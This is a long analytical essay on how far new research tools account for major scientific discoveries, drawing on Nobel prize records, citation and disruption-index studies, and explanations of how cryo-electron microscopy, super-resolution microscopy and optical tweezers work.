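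Dyson listed the DNA pictures among four cases after the Second World War in which, he wrote, new tools had created new sciences. The other three are easier to accept. Willis Lamb studied the hydrogen atom with microwave techniques that had advanced greatly during wartime work on radar. Melvin Calvin followed carbon through photosynthesis with radioactive tracers and paper chromatography, which developed from the method that Krauss dates to 1941. Radio astronomers found powerful sources at enormous distances with equipment that hardly anyone had pointed at the sky before the war.

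Krauss also argues that the gap between a new tool and the discovery it leads to has been shrinking since the 1800s. According to the publisher's summary of his book, most discoveries now come within a few years of the tool they needed. This may well be true, but the same result can arise in a simple way even if new tools have no effect on timing.

Modern experiments rely on many techniques, and the more an experiment uses, the newer the newest one is likely to be. Suppose the techniques in use are spread evenly from brand new to 40 years old, and a discovery relies on *n* of them picked at random. The newest will then be 40/(*n* + 1) years old on average. That is 20 years for one technique, 8 years for four and 4 years for nine. So if experiments became more complicated between 1850 and 2000, and a coder tends to pick the newest technique as the one that mattered, the gap between technique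 and discovery will shrink for that reason alone. We could check this by measuring the same gap for ordinary papers published in the same years. If it were just as short for them, we could learn little from the short gap for major discoveries.

### Particle accelerators

Krauss's 2026 paper lists ten tools that each led to at least four later Nobel-winning discoveries. Two of them, the particle accelerator and X-ray diffraction, have records long enough to compare when the tool appeared with when the discoveries were made.

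Nine physics prizes went at least partly to experimenters for what they found out about subatomic particles using accelerators (1959, 1961, 1968, 1976, 1980, 1984, 1988, 1990 and 1995). Krauss dates the accelerator to 1929, more than twenty years before any of these findings. But physicists kept building more powerful machines, and in nearly every case the first prize-winning results came within about seven years of the machine starting up. Brookhaven's large proton accelerator started up in 1960, and physicists there found a second kind of neutrino in 1962. The two-mile accelerator at Stanford produced its first beam in 1966, and within about two years experiments there were producing evidence that protons contain smaller particles.

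This pattern has a physical reason, which is that making a heavier particle takes a more energetic collision, and physicists can calculate roughly how much energy they need. The Bevatron's designers chose its energy with the antiproton in mind, a particle that could otherwise be made only in rare cosmic-ray collisions. So there is a very good case that the machine was necessary for several of these prizes, and the short delay suggests that it was scarce too.

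The 1976 prize is a partial exception, because one of the two winning experiments used an old accelerator. In November 1974 two groups announced the same new particle, now called the J/psi. Burton Richter's group had used a two-year-old collider at Stanford, but Samuel Ting's group had used the Brookhaven accelerator, which had been running for 14 years. Leon Lederman's group had seen a hint of the particle at Brookhaven in 1968, as a broad shoulder in a graph, but their detector was too coarse to show a clear peak. Ting's group built a much more precise one. Both discoveries needed an accelerator, but the one at Brookhaven also needed a better detector.

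### X-ray crystallography

By contrast, at least seven prizes went wholly or partly to people who used X-ray diffraction to work out the structure of molecules: two in 1962, and one each in 1964, 1988, 2003, 2006 and 2009. The 2009 prize was for work on the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins in cells. Researchers published its detailed structure in 2000, 88 years after the date Krauss gives for the technique.

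The technique improved a great deal in those 88 years. In 1953 Max Perutz found that he could recover information that X-ray pictures lose by attaching heavy atoms to the protein haemoglobin. Later crystallographers had computers and much brighter X-ray sources. Sometimes, though, the hardest part was preparing the sample, because X-ray crystallography requires a crystal and many biological molecules are very hard to crystallise. Hartmut Michel shared the 1988 chemistry prize for the structure of a protein complex that some bacteria use to capture light. Such complexes sit in cell membranes, and many chemists doubted that they could form good crystals until Michel grew some in the early 1980s. Ada Yonath grew her first ribosome crystals in 1980 and then spent two decades improving them.

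If a recipe for growing crystals counts as a new technique, these prizes also belong in the broad count. That seems fair for Michel, whose approach helped other people crystallise other membrane proteins, but less so when a recipe works for only one molecule. Either way, all seven prizes needed X-ray diffraction, which had stopped being the limiting factor long before most of them.

### Was the discovery only waiting for the tool?

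The detection of gravitational waves is one of the clearest cases in the Nobel record of a discovery that needed a new tool. Einstein predicted these ripples in space in 1916, and physicists had been trying to detect them since the 1960s. The LIGO detectors had to register a change in length of about one ten-thousandth of the width of a proton, according to Krauss. An earlier version of LIGO searched for years and found nothing. After a major upgrade, the detectors picked up a wave in September 2015, within days of being ready. The idea was a century old and many people were looking, so a sensitive enough detector was probably all that was missing.

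Even for LIGO, whether the tool was necessary depends on how we describe the finding. LIGO was necessary to detect a gravitational wave directly, but there was already strong evidence that the waves exist. In 1974, Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pair of dead stars, and later measurements showed that their orbit was shrinking at the rate that gravitational waves should cause. Hulse and Taylor won the 1993 physics prize for discovering the pair.

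Discoveries that involve luck are a harder test, since nobody can be waiting for a tool to find something they don't expect. Krauss's *Predictable serendipity* (2026), a study of chance in more than 750 major discoveries, found that scientists reported a lucky moment in about one in six. It attributes most of this luck to using a powerful new tool for the first time. If so, the lucky finding comes soon after the tool, and other researchers with the same tool could have made it.

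Two of the study's four main examples relied on tools that were not new. Röntgen discovered X-rays with a kind of tube that many laboratories already had. Baruch Blumberg came across the hepatitis B virus in the 1960s through gel diffusion, a technique from the 1940s that shows whether substances in two blood samples react with each other. Both discoveries needed these tools, and other people could have used them to make the same discoveries. But they had the tools for years and did not, which suggests that the tools were not what was scarce. Blumberg's advantage was that he was testing an unusually wide range of blood samples.

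The argument that others could have made the same finding therefore needs dates for both the tool and the finding. If several groups reach the same result within a year or two of getting a new tool, the tool was probably what they had all lacked, but probably not if they had already had it for twenty years. Simultaneous discovery alone is weak evidence, because it also happens in theoretical work. Three groups independently published the theory behind the Higgs particle in 1964 without a new instrument.

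Krauss makes the stronger claim that many discoveries are almost inevitable once the right tool exists. Even so, they may take a long time. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* explains that after an invention becomes technically possible and worth paying for, somebody still has to have the idea, care enough to spend years on an uncertain project, and get free of other work. Most of this applies to discoveries as well. For example, a researcher with a new microscope still has to choose what to look at.

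The first planet found around a Sun-like star is another example in *Predictable serendipity*, and it fits the theory better. Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz announced it in October 1995, about two years after their new spectrograph in the south of France began operating. The planet was about as heavy as Jupiter but circled its star in four days, which almost nobody had expected. In California, Geoffrey Marcy and Paul Butler had been measuring stars with another precise method since 1987. They confirmed the planet within days and announced two more within a few months. All three discoveries required a precise spectrograph. Mayor and Queloz had needed a new one, but Marcy and Butler already had much of the data for their two planets and had not finished analysing it.

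## Do other measures of important science agree with the Nobel record?

The counts so far depend on the choices of a few committees in Sweden, which may not be a fair sample of important science. Citation counts, a measure of how far a paper displaces older work, and a survey of how new fields began also indicate that tools played a large role, but the results differ on how large it was and which tools mattered.

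### How narrow the Nobel sample is

*Work honored by Nobel prizes clusters heavily in a few scientific fields* (Ioannidis, Cristea and Boyack, 2020) placed the science prizes of 1995 to 2017 on a map of research that groups 63 million documents by their citations to one another. Each laureate was represented by one key paper, usually the most cited of their first- or last-author papers in the official background document. Each of the 69 prizes counted as one point, divided among its laureates.

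Five of the 114 fields on the map accounted for 52.4% of the prizes: particle physics (14%), cell biology (12.1%), atomic physics (10.9%), neuroscience (10.1%) and molecular chemistry (5.3%). Only 10.2% of all papers are in those five fields. Just 36 fields had any share of a prize. Some of the others, such as law and medieval studies, fall outside Nobel's categories, but oncology, geoscience, plant science and fluid mechanics also had no share.

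In physics, particle and atomic physics together account for 14.7 of the 23 prizes. Both fields depend on special equipment such as accelerators, detectors and lasers, so the physics committee's preference for these fields may raise the number of prizes linked to tools. But planetary scientists and geoscientists also use special equipment, such as spacecraft, seismometers and deep drills, so the number might not fall if the committee honoured their fields too.

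Two fields on the map, medical imaging and analytical chemistry, are largely about measurement. Medical imaging received 1.8 prizes, about the same rate per paper as particle physics. Analytical chemistry, which develops ways of finding out what a sample contains, publishes more than twice as much as medical imaging but received a third of one prize. These numbers are too small to show a general bias for or against tools.

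### Three names and a long wait

The limit of three laureates per prize probably favours small instruments over large ones. Glaser was clearly the inventor of the bubble chamber, but nobody could fairly pick three people for the Human Genome Project, which has never won. A committee can still honour a large instrument's leaders, as the physics committee did for LIGO. The limit also makes it awkward to reward a finding that several groups reached together, so its overall effect on the share of prizes that go to tools is unclear.

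Counting other prestigious prizes instead would not remove this problem. *The missing Nobels* (Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule, 2026) studied the 99 scientific prizes that it ranked as most prestigious. The 784 awards made from 2015 to 2024 named 1.9 people on average, and only two went to a team as a whole. One of those was the 2020 Breakthrough Prize for the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration, which took the first picture of a black hole. Agarwal and colleagues also found that engineering and computer science receive few of these prizes relative to their size, and many toolmakers work in those fields.

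The committees' preference for results that have held up over time should favor tools over theories. Other laboratories can try a new technique and soon know whether it works, whereas Englert and Higgs waited almost half a century for someone to find their particle. Whether the preference also favors tools over findings is less clear, because other groups can often confirm a finding quickly too. A long wait can even hurt a toolmaker's chances. By the time a committee is sure that a microscope was important, better microscopes may have replaced it, and the discoveries made with it may be more famous than the instrument.

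### The most cited papers

Citation counts depend on the habits of millions of authors rather than on a committee. In 2014, Van Noorden, Maher and Nuzzo published a list in *Nature* of the 100 most cited papers. Many of these papers propose research methods, and *Citation concept analysis (CCA)* (2019) suggests that this is because scientists are conservative about methods and keep using the same ones for a long time.

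A separate ranking drawn from Google Scholar, in *A two-sided academic landscape* (2016), had three laboratory methods at the top as of May 2014:

- Oliver Lowry's 1951 paper on measuring how much protein a sample contains had 253,671 citations.
- Ulrich Laemmli's 1970 paper had 221,680. Biologists cite it for a way of separating proteins by size in a gel.
- Marion Bradford's 1976 paper, on a quicker way of measuring protein with a dye, had 185,749.

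None of the three won a Nobel prize. Laemmli's paper also shows how hard it is to classify papers by their own descriptions. Its title describes a finding about how a virus assembles its head and does not mention the gel.

In April 2025 *Nature* published two lists of the most-cited papers, one for all time and one for this century, and papers on software rank high in both. *The usefulness of tools*, a note from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, reports that the paper on DESeq2, a program for comparing gene activity, ranks 26th of all time and 18th this century. Papers on two versions of CLUSTAL, a program for lining up DNA or protein sequences, rank 37th and 83rd of all time. The University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars* reports that three of the university's four papers in this century's top 25 concern AI, including the 2012 paper on AlexNet, a neural network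 for recognising images, which ranks eighth.

One weakness of these lists as a guide to importance is that authors cite a methods paper because they used the method. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019) describes a study by Small (2018) of the 1,000 most cited papers in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical articles. Small classed 55% of them as methods papers and examined the roughly 646,000 sentences in which other authors cited the 1,000 papers. The word "using" appeared in about 43% of the sentences citing a methods paper, against 6% for other papers. That word alone could distinguish the two kinds of paper with 89.5% accuracy.

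A citation to Lowry therefore usually means that researchers measured some protein. Many of them could have learned the same thing with a different test, and Lowry's test did not suggest what they should study. A discovery can also be important because it opens a new question, but citations are a poor measure of this. Physicists heavily cited the two 1974 papers announcing the J/psi particle, but soon stopped. *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review* reports that the average age of those citations is under three years. The discovery won a Nobel prize within two years and quickly became common knowledge.

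The key papers that Ioannidis and colleagues picked show the same mismatch. A typical one had fewer citations than 435 other publications from within a year of it. Only the 2004 paper on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, had more citations than anything else from its time.

Citations and prizes are related, however. Each year experts at the data company Clarivate choose "Citation Laureates" from among researchers with very highly cited papers. By 2025, 83 of them had gone on to win a Nobel prize, according to Research Information's *Clarivate unveils Citation Laureates 2025* (2025). Lists for a single field can also be more mixed than *Nature*'s. The Transmitter's *What are the most-cited neuroscience papers from the past 30 years?* (2025) found new techniques and AI near the top, but also prizewinning work on painkillers and ion channels.

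### Methods papers below the top

Methods papers dominate the few hundred most cited papers of all, but being a methods paper does not seem to make an article much more likely to reach the top 1%. In *The rise of methods-driven science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) trained a program to recognise methods papers and ran it on 3.1 million articles from 1980 to 2019. Methods papers made up 30% to 40% of articles at every citation level they sampled, from the top 1% to the bottom 1%.

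The program learned from ten pairs of journals, each matching a methods journal such as *Nature Methods* with a general journal of similar scope. It classifies papers by the words in their titles and abstracts, and it was right 93.9% of the time on papers from these journals. That figure measures how well it tells the two kinds of journal apart, so it could still misclassify a paper that merely describes its technique at length as a methods paper.

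Krauss and colleagues also report that the share of methods papers doubled, from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019. In the top 1%, the share rose by 0.11 percentage points a year until the late 1980s and then by 3.42 points a year between 1988 and 1991. They credit cheap computers and digital instruments, but part of the jump may be due to missing abstracts. Web of Science, the database they used, has few abstracts for papers from before 1991, so for many older papers the program would have had little more than a title to work with. They used their second database, Scopus, mainly for the years from the mid-1990s on, so it can't be used to check this.

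If the doubling is real, it does not yet show in the Nobel prizes, where the narrow count is about as high now as in the 1990s. The prizes may lag, since they reward old work.

### Do methods displace older work?

Citation counts show how much attention a paper received, but not whether it changed what other scientists did. Leahey, Lee and Funk (2023), in *What Types of Novelty Are Most Disruptive?*, tried to measure the second. They used the CD index, which Funk and Owen-Smith had proposed in 2017. To compute it for a paper, take all later papers that cite it or anything in its reference list and sort them into three groups. Let *i* be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only the references. Then

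CD = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

The index runs from −1 to 1. Leahey and colleagues call a paper with a high score disruptive, meaning that later papers tend to cite it without citing its references. A negative score means that more later papers cite it with its references than without them. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 20 cite only the references, the score is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4.

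Leahey and colleagues studied Citation Classics, a series of essays in which researchers explained how their highly cited papers came about. They used computer analysis of the essays to identify each paper's new methods, theories and results. Papers with new methods tended to be more disruptive, while those with new theories tended to be less disruptive. New results had no robust effect on disruptiveness.

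In *Innovation by Displacement*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) used machine learning to test the same idea on 41 million papers. They also found that methods were more disruptive than theories, which tended to be novel but rarely displaced a field's dominant ideas.

The scores are hard to interpret, partly because of *k*. *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026) notes that this term tends to dominate the index. Suppose the paper in the example had also cited one very famous work, so that *k* was 10,000 instead of 20. Its score would drop from 0.4 to 0.004, although the paper and its readers would be the same. Multiplying the index by a paper's citations, which Funk and Owen-Smith also proposed, would instead inflate the scores of heavily cited papers like Lowry's. A paper with a score of 0.002 and 200,000 citations would get 400, ahead of one with a score of 0.5 and 600 citations, which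 would get 300.

Even without the multiplication, methods may score higher on the index than theories that changed science just as much. A biologist who measures protein with Bradford's dye cites Bradford and has no reason to cite the chemistry behind it, whereas a physicist who works on a new theory usually has to cite the old one too. Li and colleagues use Bradford's paper as an example of a field's core not changing, because nothing has replaced it in nearly fifty years.

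Two studies agree, but the evidence is not settled. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023) points out that an earlier study by Shibayama and Wang, which used a different design, had results that seem to contradict those of Leahey and colleagues.

### Tools that became fields

A tool can also start a new field. Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, traced the origins of more than 350 fields and found that about a quarter of them are themselves methods or tools. His examples include laser physics, X-ray crystallography, econometrics and computer science. New statistical techniques, X-ray devices, microscopes and spectrometers each made more than ten fields possible.

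This comes closer than citations do to measuring whether a tool opened new questions. The result still depends heavily on what counts as a field and how scientists name fields. Crystallographers named their field after a technique, but they could have called most of their work structural chemistry. Computer science has deep questions, such as which problems no computer can solve, so calling the whole discipline a tool is generous.

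Krauss also claims that how fast scientists create tools mainly determines how fast new fields open. His method cannot show this, because he began with existing fields and worked back to the tools behind them. Testing the claim would require starting with a list of new tools and counting how many led to a new field within, say, twenty years. If most did not, something besides tools must help determine when fields open.

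### Where the measures agree

Krauss classed a quarter of fields and 28% of Nobel discoveries as tools, but used much the same idea of a tool for both counts. Small's separate count gives 55%, but it covers only the top of the biomedical literature. The best-supported point of agreement is that new tools make up a substantial part of important science. The measures also agree to some extent that theories are a smaller or less disruptive part, though the evidence for this is Greenwald's coding of the prizes and an index that may favour methods.

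The measures disagree most about which tools were important. Citation counts favour cheap procedures and free software that thousands of laboratories can use. LIGO and IceCube could never be cited as often, since each is a single facility whose data most scientists will never use. A Nobel committee can honour an instrument for one spectacular result, and it has passed over the three methods at the top of the Google Scholar list. A few tools do well by both standards. The inventors of PCR and of the standard early method of DNA sequencing won Nobel prizes, and biologists have cited the papers describing these methods an enormous number of times.

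## How do cryo-electron microscopy, super-resolution microscopy and optical tweezers work?

The developers of cryo-electron microscopy, super-resolution microscopy and optical tweezers won Nobel Prizes between 2014 and 2018. Biologists use these tools to study molecules that are mostly a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Counting prizes can't settle how much of inventing such tools is reasoning, or whether people could have reached the same findings by thinking harder about the data they already had. Knowing how the tools work helps answer both questions.

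### Cryo-electron microscopy

An electron microscope forms its image with electrons instead of light. Their wavelength is so short that it hardly limits the detail, but biological samples cause other problems. The worst is that the beam destroys cells, which Ladislaus Marton pointed out in 1934, soon after Ernst Ruska had demonstrated the first electron microscope (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The development of cryo-electron microscopy*, 2017). The microscope also holds its sample in a vacuum, so the water in the sample evaporates. Most electrons pass straight through a protein, so the picture has very little contrast. The sample also tends to move under the beam, which blurs the picture.

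The first common workaround, negative staining, dates from the 1940s. Microscopists embedded the sample in a heavy-metal salt, which scatters electrons strongly, resists the beam and stops the sample from collapsing as it dries. The image shows the salt around a protein, so at best it gives the protein's outline.

Microscopists had to use very few electrons to see the protein itself, because electrons damage it. In 1975 Richard Henderson and Nigel Unwin kept the damage small with a dose of about one electron per square ångström. An ångström (Å) is a tenth of a nanometre, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 Å apart. Henderson and Unwin's images had a contrast of about 1%.

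At that dose, a patch 10 Å wide and 10 Å high receives roughly 100 electrons on average. Electrons arrive at random, so the actual number varies by about 10 from one patch to the next. The protein changes that number by only about 1. The signal is therefore about a tenth of the noise, and a viewer would see only speckle in the image.

Averaging gets round this. If microscopists photograph many copies of the same molecule and add up the images, the signal *S* is the same every time, so *n* images give *nS*. The noise differs from image to image and partly cancels, so it grows only as the square root of *n*. With σ for the noise in one image, the ratio becomes

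signal-to-noise after *n* images = *nS* / (√*n* × σ) = √*n* × (*S*/σ)

Averaging ten thousand images therefore improves the ratio a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10 in the example. Averaging also limits the damage, because it spreads the total dose over many copies and each copy receives little of it. In the early 1970s, Robert Glaeser measured how quickly the beam damages proteins and concluded that low doses would make averaging unavoidable.

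A crystal holds a huge number of copies of a molecule facing the same way, so its signal is already an average over them. In 1990 Henderson and colleagues used flat crystals of bacteriorhodopsin, a protein from the membrane of a salt-loving microbe, to get the first high-resolution structure from cryo-electron microscopy. They could make out the side chains of its amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. But they needed a crystal containing millions of molecules, and growing it was still an obstacle, as in X-ray crystallography.

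### Averaging without a crystal

Molecules floating in water lie in random places and face in random directions. Before researchers can average their images, they have to work out the position and orientation of each molecule from an image in which it barely shows. Joachim Frank began working on this problem in the mid-1970s. His basic method was cross-correlation, in which a computer shifts one image across another, multiplies the two pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. The total is highest where the two molecules overlap. In 1977 Frank and Owen Saxton calculated that the method should work even at electron doses low enough to leave the molecules intact.

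The next step was to sort the images by viewing direction, and Frank and Marin van Heel presented a method for this in 1981. An image with *n* pixels is a list of *n* brightness values, so it corresponds to a point in *n*-dimensional space. Images of molecules seen from the same side form a cluster in that space. Averaging the images in each cluster gives a much cleaner picture of the molecule from one side.

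Each of these pictures is still flat and, like a medical X-ray, overlays everything along the line of sight. In 1968, David DeRosier and Aaron Klug showed how to calculate a three-dimensional shape from such projections. They chose the tail of a virus because it is a spiral, so a single image showed its repeating unit from 21 directions. In 1986 and 1987, Frank and Michael Radermacher found a general method for molecules with no symmetry. They photographed the same molecules twice, once with the sample tilted by 50 degrees. The untilted picture shows which molecules lie on the same side and how far each is turned, so a computer can calculate the direction from which each appears in the tilted picture.

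### Freezing water into glass

Cooling the sample seemed likely to keep the water in place and make the proteins more resistant to the electron beam. Glaeser and Kenneth Taylor confirmed this with frozen protein crystals in the 1970s. But when molecules are frozen in plain water, ordinary ice crystals scatter electrons so strongly that they obscure the sample's signal, and they can change the sample's structure as they form.

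Basile Luyet had realised in the 1940s that very fast cooling might solve this by turning water solid before its molecules could line up into crystals. This vitrified water is a kind of glass. Theory predicted that nobody could cool liquid water fast enough in practice, and scientists were still arguing about whether it was possible when Brüggeller and Mayer vitrified tiny droplets in 1980.

A year later Jacques Dubochet and Alasdair McDowall had a method that worked for microscopy. They sprayed water onto a thin carbon film and plunged it into liquid ethane or propane at about −190 °C, which froze the water into a glass. The glass turned into ordinary ice if it warmed to about −140 °C, but it lasted below −160 °C. By 1984 Dubochet's group could make an unsupported film of water thin enough to vitrify and just thick enough for one layer of molecules. Their pictures of viruses in these films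 had impressive contrast, and laboratories everywhere now use the method.

### Better detectors and the current record

In 1995 Henderson calculated that averaging about 10,000 images of single molecules, without crystals, should be enough for a resolution of about 3 Å, as long as the molecule weighed more than about 50,000 times as much as a hydrogen atom. Haemoglobin, at 64,000, is just above that threshold. At 3 Å a scientist can fit a model of the atoms into the picture.

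Microscopists could not reach this at the time, partly because their cameras were too noisy. Digital cameras converted the electrons into light before recording an image, which added noise, so many people still preferred photographic film for their best images. Direct electron detectors, which became widely available in 2012 and 2013, recorded the electrons themselves and were less noisy than film. They were also fast enough to take a short video of the sample, so software could track its movement and correct the blur.

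Results followed quickly. In 2013 Yifan Cheng, David Julius and colleagues published the structure of TRPV1, the protein that makes chillies taste hot, at a resolution of 3.4 Å. Julius shared the 2021 medicine prize, partly for discovering the protein. Other teams have since pictured molecular machines such as the needle that *Salmonella* bacteria use to attack cells (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *They captured life in atomic detail*, 2017).

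*Comparative assessment of crystallographic and cryo‐EM models in the Protein Data Bank* (Wlodawer, Rubach and colleagues, 2026) compared 30,139 electron microscopy structures with 97,200 crystal structures, all from the main public archive and released between 2015 and 2025. The cryo-electron microscopy structures had a median resolution of 3.3 Å, and the sharpest reached 1.09 Å. Crystal structures were generally sharper, with a median of 2.0 Å and a best of 0.48 Å. For ribosomes, however, the best structures now come from cryo-electron microscopy.

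The record sample was apoferritin, the hollow shell in which cells store iron. It consists of 24 identical parts, so one image of the shell provides 24 views of the same protein. All seven structures that Wlodawer and colleagues list at around 1.3 Å or better are of apoferritin or a similar symmetrical shell.

Collecting more images is a slow way to improve on this. Danev, Yanagisawa and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic resolution cryo-EM at 200 keV*, reached 1.24 Å on a relatively cheap microscope with 615,000 images of apoferritin, which they picked from 56 hours of recording. They also measured how resolution improves with the number of images. The relationship is

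ln *N* = constant + *B* / (2*d*²)

where *N* is the number of images, *d* is the resolution, and *B* measures how quickly fine detail fades with a given microscope and sample. They found a *B* of 39 Å². On that figure, going from 1.24 Å to 1.19 Å should take about three times as many images, and a map at 1.19 Å in *Measurement of charges and chemical bonding in a cryo-EM structure* did take more than two million. Reaching 1.0 Å would take about 900 times as many, or nearly six years of continuous recording. A microscope or sample with a lower *B* is a far better way to get there.

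### Could anyone have worked out the structures?

Before 2013, biologists knew TRPV1's amino acid sequence and had measured the electric current that flows through it. They could guess from better-known channels that four copies of the protein surround a pore. But no calculation available then could predict the positions of its atoms from the sequence. AlphaFold can often do this now, though it had to be trained on measured structures.

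A protein that changes shape as it works is even harder to study. Freezing catches copies of the protein at different moments, and researchers can separate the shapes by sorting the images. A crystal usually holds every copy in much the same shape, so the older crystal data contained little of this variation.

Much of the invention was still reasoning. Frank's methods are mathematics and software, and Henderson's 1995 estimate was a calculation. But the theoretical prediction about water was wrong, and only an experiment could settle the matter. The detectors also had to be built. The case that the method should work was largely complete by 1995, but near-atomic structures of small molecules without much symmetry arrived 18 years later. The detectors were the last thing missing, but some of that wait was also for better electron sources, steadier sample holders, faster computers and new software.

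### Super-resolution microscopy

Electron microscopes are very difficult to use on living cells, so biologists watch these cells with light microscopes. In fluorescence microscopy, they attach a glowing label, such as the jellyfish protein GFP, to one type of protein. They then shine light of one colour on the cell and photograph the glow, which is a slightly different colour.

Light waves spread out as they pass through a lens, so even a single molecule appears as a blurred spot. In 1873 Ernst Abbe worked out how close two points can be before their spots merge:

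*d* = λ / (2*n* sin α) = λ / (2 × NA)

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. It equals *n* sin α, where *n* is the refractive index of the material between lens and sample, and α is half the cone's angle. With green light of 500 nm and a very good lens with a numerical aperture of 1.4, the limit is 500/2.8, or about 180 nm.

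A bacterium such as *E. coli* is about 1,000 nm across, so only five or six such spots fit across it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Super-resolved fluorescence microscopy* (2014) suggests this may be why biologists once thought bacteria were primitive organisms with little inside them.

People had already found ways to improve on the limit. Lighting the sample with a striped pattern improves resolution up to twofold. In the early 1990s Eric Betzig reached a resolution of about 20 nm by holding an opening narrower than the wavelength of light almost against the sample, but his technique was awkward and worked only on surfaces.

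### Switching off the edge of the spot

Stefan Hell's method, stimulated emission depletion (STED), uses two laser beams. The first excites the labels in a spot of the usual size, about 180 nm across. The second is redder and forms a ring with a dark centre. It makes the excited labels in the ring release their energy immediately as light of the beam's own colour, which a filter can block. Only the labels in the dark centre glow normally. The microscope moves this small glowing region across the sample and builds up a picture point by point.

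The ring obeys Abbe's limit as well, so it isn't obvious why its centre should give a finer picture. The answer is that a label can only be on or off. Once the second beam is strong enough to switch a label off, more light makes no difference to that label. But turning up the beam also strengthens the faint light close to the centre of the ring, until that too is enough to switch labels off. The region that can still glow gets smaller and smaller:

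*d* = λ / (2*n* sin α × √(1 + *I*/*I*s))

*I* is the peak intensity of the second beam, and *I*s is a constant that depends on how easily the beam switches the label off. When *I* is zero, the formula reduces to Abbe's. When *I* is 8 times *I*s, the square root is 3 and the spot shrinks from 180 nm to 60 nm. At 80 times, the square root is 9 and the spot is 20 nm wide. The formula sets no minimum width, but each halving takes about four times as much light, and intense light harms cells.

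Hell and Jan Wichmann published the principle in 1994, while Hell was working in Finland, and calculated the conditions it would need. The idea was controversial. Back in Germany, Hell and his colleagues demonstrated it in 2000 by improving the resolution along the beam from about 500 nm to 100 nm. Resolution is normally worse in that direction than across the beam.

### Locating one molecule at a time

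The other route depends on a simple fact about blurred spots. If a spot comes from a single molecule, the molecule must be at its centre, and one can find the centre much more precisely than the width of the spot would suggest. Each particle of light, or photon, that reaches the camera is a rough measurement of the molecule's position. Averaging *N* of them reduces the error in the same way as averaging images does in cryo-electron microscopy:

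error ≈ *d* / √*N*

If *d* is 180 nm, the molecule's measured position is precise to about 18 nm with 100 photons and about 2 nm with 10,000. These figures don't account for stray light or the size of the camera's pixels, which both reduce the precision.

The method fails if two glowing molecules are closer together than Abbe's limit, because their spots merge. But a detailed picture needs labels closer together than that. Showing details of 20 nm requires a label at least every 10 nm or so, just as a drawing made of dots cannot show anything finer than the gaps between them.

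Betzig proposed a solution in 1995. If the labels differed in some property such as colour, a microscopist could locate one sparse group at a time and combine all the positions into one dense picture. There was no good way to do this at the time. Betzig had already decided to leave academic science, and he went to work in private industry.

In 1989 William Moerner became the first to detect a single light-absorbing molecule inside a solid. In 1997 he and his colleagues made the discovery that was still missing, while looking at single molecules of a GFP variant. The molecules unexpectedly blinked on and off and then went dark, but a flash of violet light made them glow again. In 2002 George Patterson and Jennifer Lippincott-Schwartz engineered a version of GFP that stays dark until violet light activates it.

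When Betzig heard about this protein, he realised that the groups could glow at different times instead of in different colours. He published the result in 2006 with colleagues including Lippincott-Schwartz and Harald Hess. A weak violet pulse activates a few labels at random. Blue light makes them glow while the camera records them, and eventually destroys them, so that the next few can be activated. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize 2014 in Chemistry* (2014) explains that the glowing proteins in each picture were more than 200 nm apart, and that Betzig overlaid about a thousand pictures to get the final image. It showed how a protein was distributed in the membrane of a lysosome, a small sac in which cells break down waste.

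### What super-resolution microscopy added

Biologists can now watch disease-related proteins clump together and follow cell division in much finer detail, according to *How the optical microscope became a nanoscope* (2014). In 2013 Ke Xu, Guisheng Zhong and Xiaowei Zhuang unexpectedly found that actin, a protein that helps cells keep their shape, forms rings along nerve fibres at regular intervals of about 190 nm. The rings blur together in an ordinary light microscope.

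The spacing between the rings is close to the length of spectrin, a protein that links them. Biologists already knew how spectrin and actin form a net under the surface of red blood cells, so the rings make sense in hindsight, and a bold theorist could perhaps have proposed them. But the net in red blood cells is arranged differently, and only a picture of the nerve fibre could show which arrangement it had.

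Reasoning played a larger part in super-resolution microscopy than in cryo-electron microscopy. Abbe's formula still correctly describes how tightly a lens can focus light, but Hell and Betzig realised that it need not limit the resolution of an image if neighbouring molecules glow at different times. For STED, the idea may well have been what was missing, since Einstein had described stimulated emission in 1917 and lasers were more than 30 years old when Hell and Wichmann wrote their paper. Hell still needed another six years to demonstrate that it worked.

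A lack of suitable labels seems to have delayed the second method more than a lack of ideas. Betzig carried out his proposal 11 years after making it. Zhuang's group and one led by Samuel Hess published similar methods later that same year, which also suggests that the labels had been the obstacle. Moerner discovered the blinking by observing molecules, and it surprised him. Theory probably wouldn't have predicted it, because it depends on the chemical details of one particular protein.

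### Optical tweezers

Microscopes show where molecules are, but they cannot pull on them. Many proteins work by producing force. Kinesin, for example, carries cargo around the cell along stiff tubes called microtubules. Measuring its force requires a tool that can hold a tiny object in water and yield slightly when the protein pulls.

Light can do this because it carries momentum. James Clerk Maxwell showed in 1873 that light should exert pressure, and experimenters confirmed this in the early 1900s, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Groundbreaking inventions in laser physics* (2018) recounts. An object that absorbs a beam of power *P* feels a force of *P*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light. For a 10-milliwatt laser, that is about 33 piconewtons, or trillionths of a newton. This force is too weak to notice on an everyday object, but it is several times the roughly 5 piconewtons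 with which a single kinesin molecule pulls.

In 1970 Arthur Ashkin, who later won half of the 2018 physics prize for optical tweezers, aimed a laser at tiny transparent beads in water. The beam pushed them forward, as he had intended, and also drew them towards its bright centre.

The sideways pull comes from the way a bead bends light. If the bead lies to the left of the beam's centre, more light passes through its right side than its left. Like a small lens, the bead bends the light on its right side towards the left, so the bead recoils to the right, towards the centre. Physicists call this the gradient force because it points towards brighter light.

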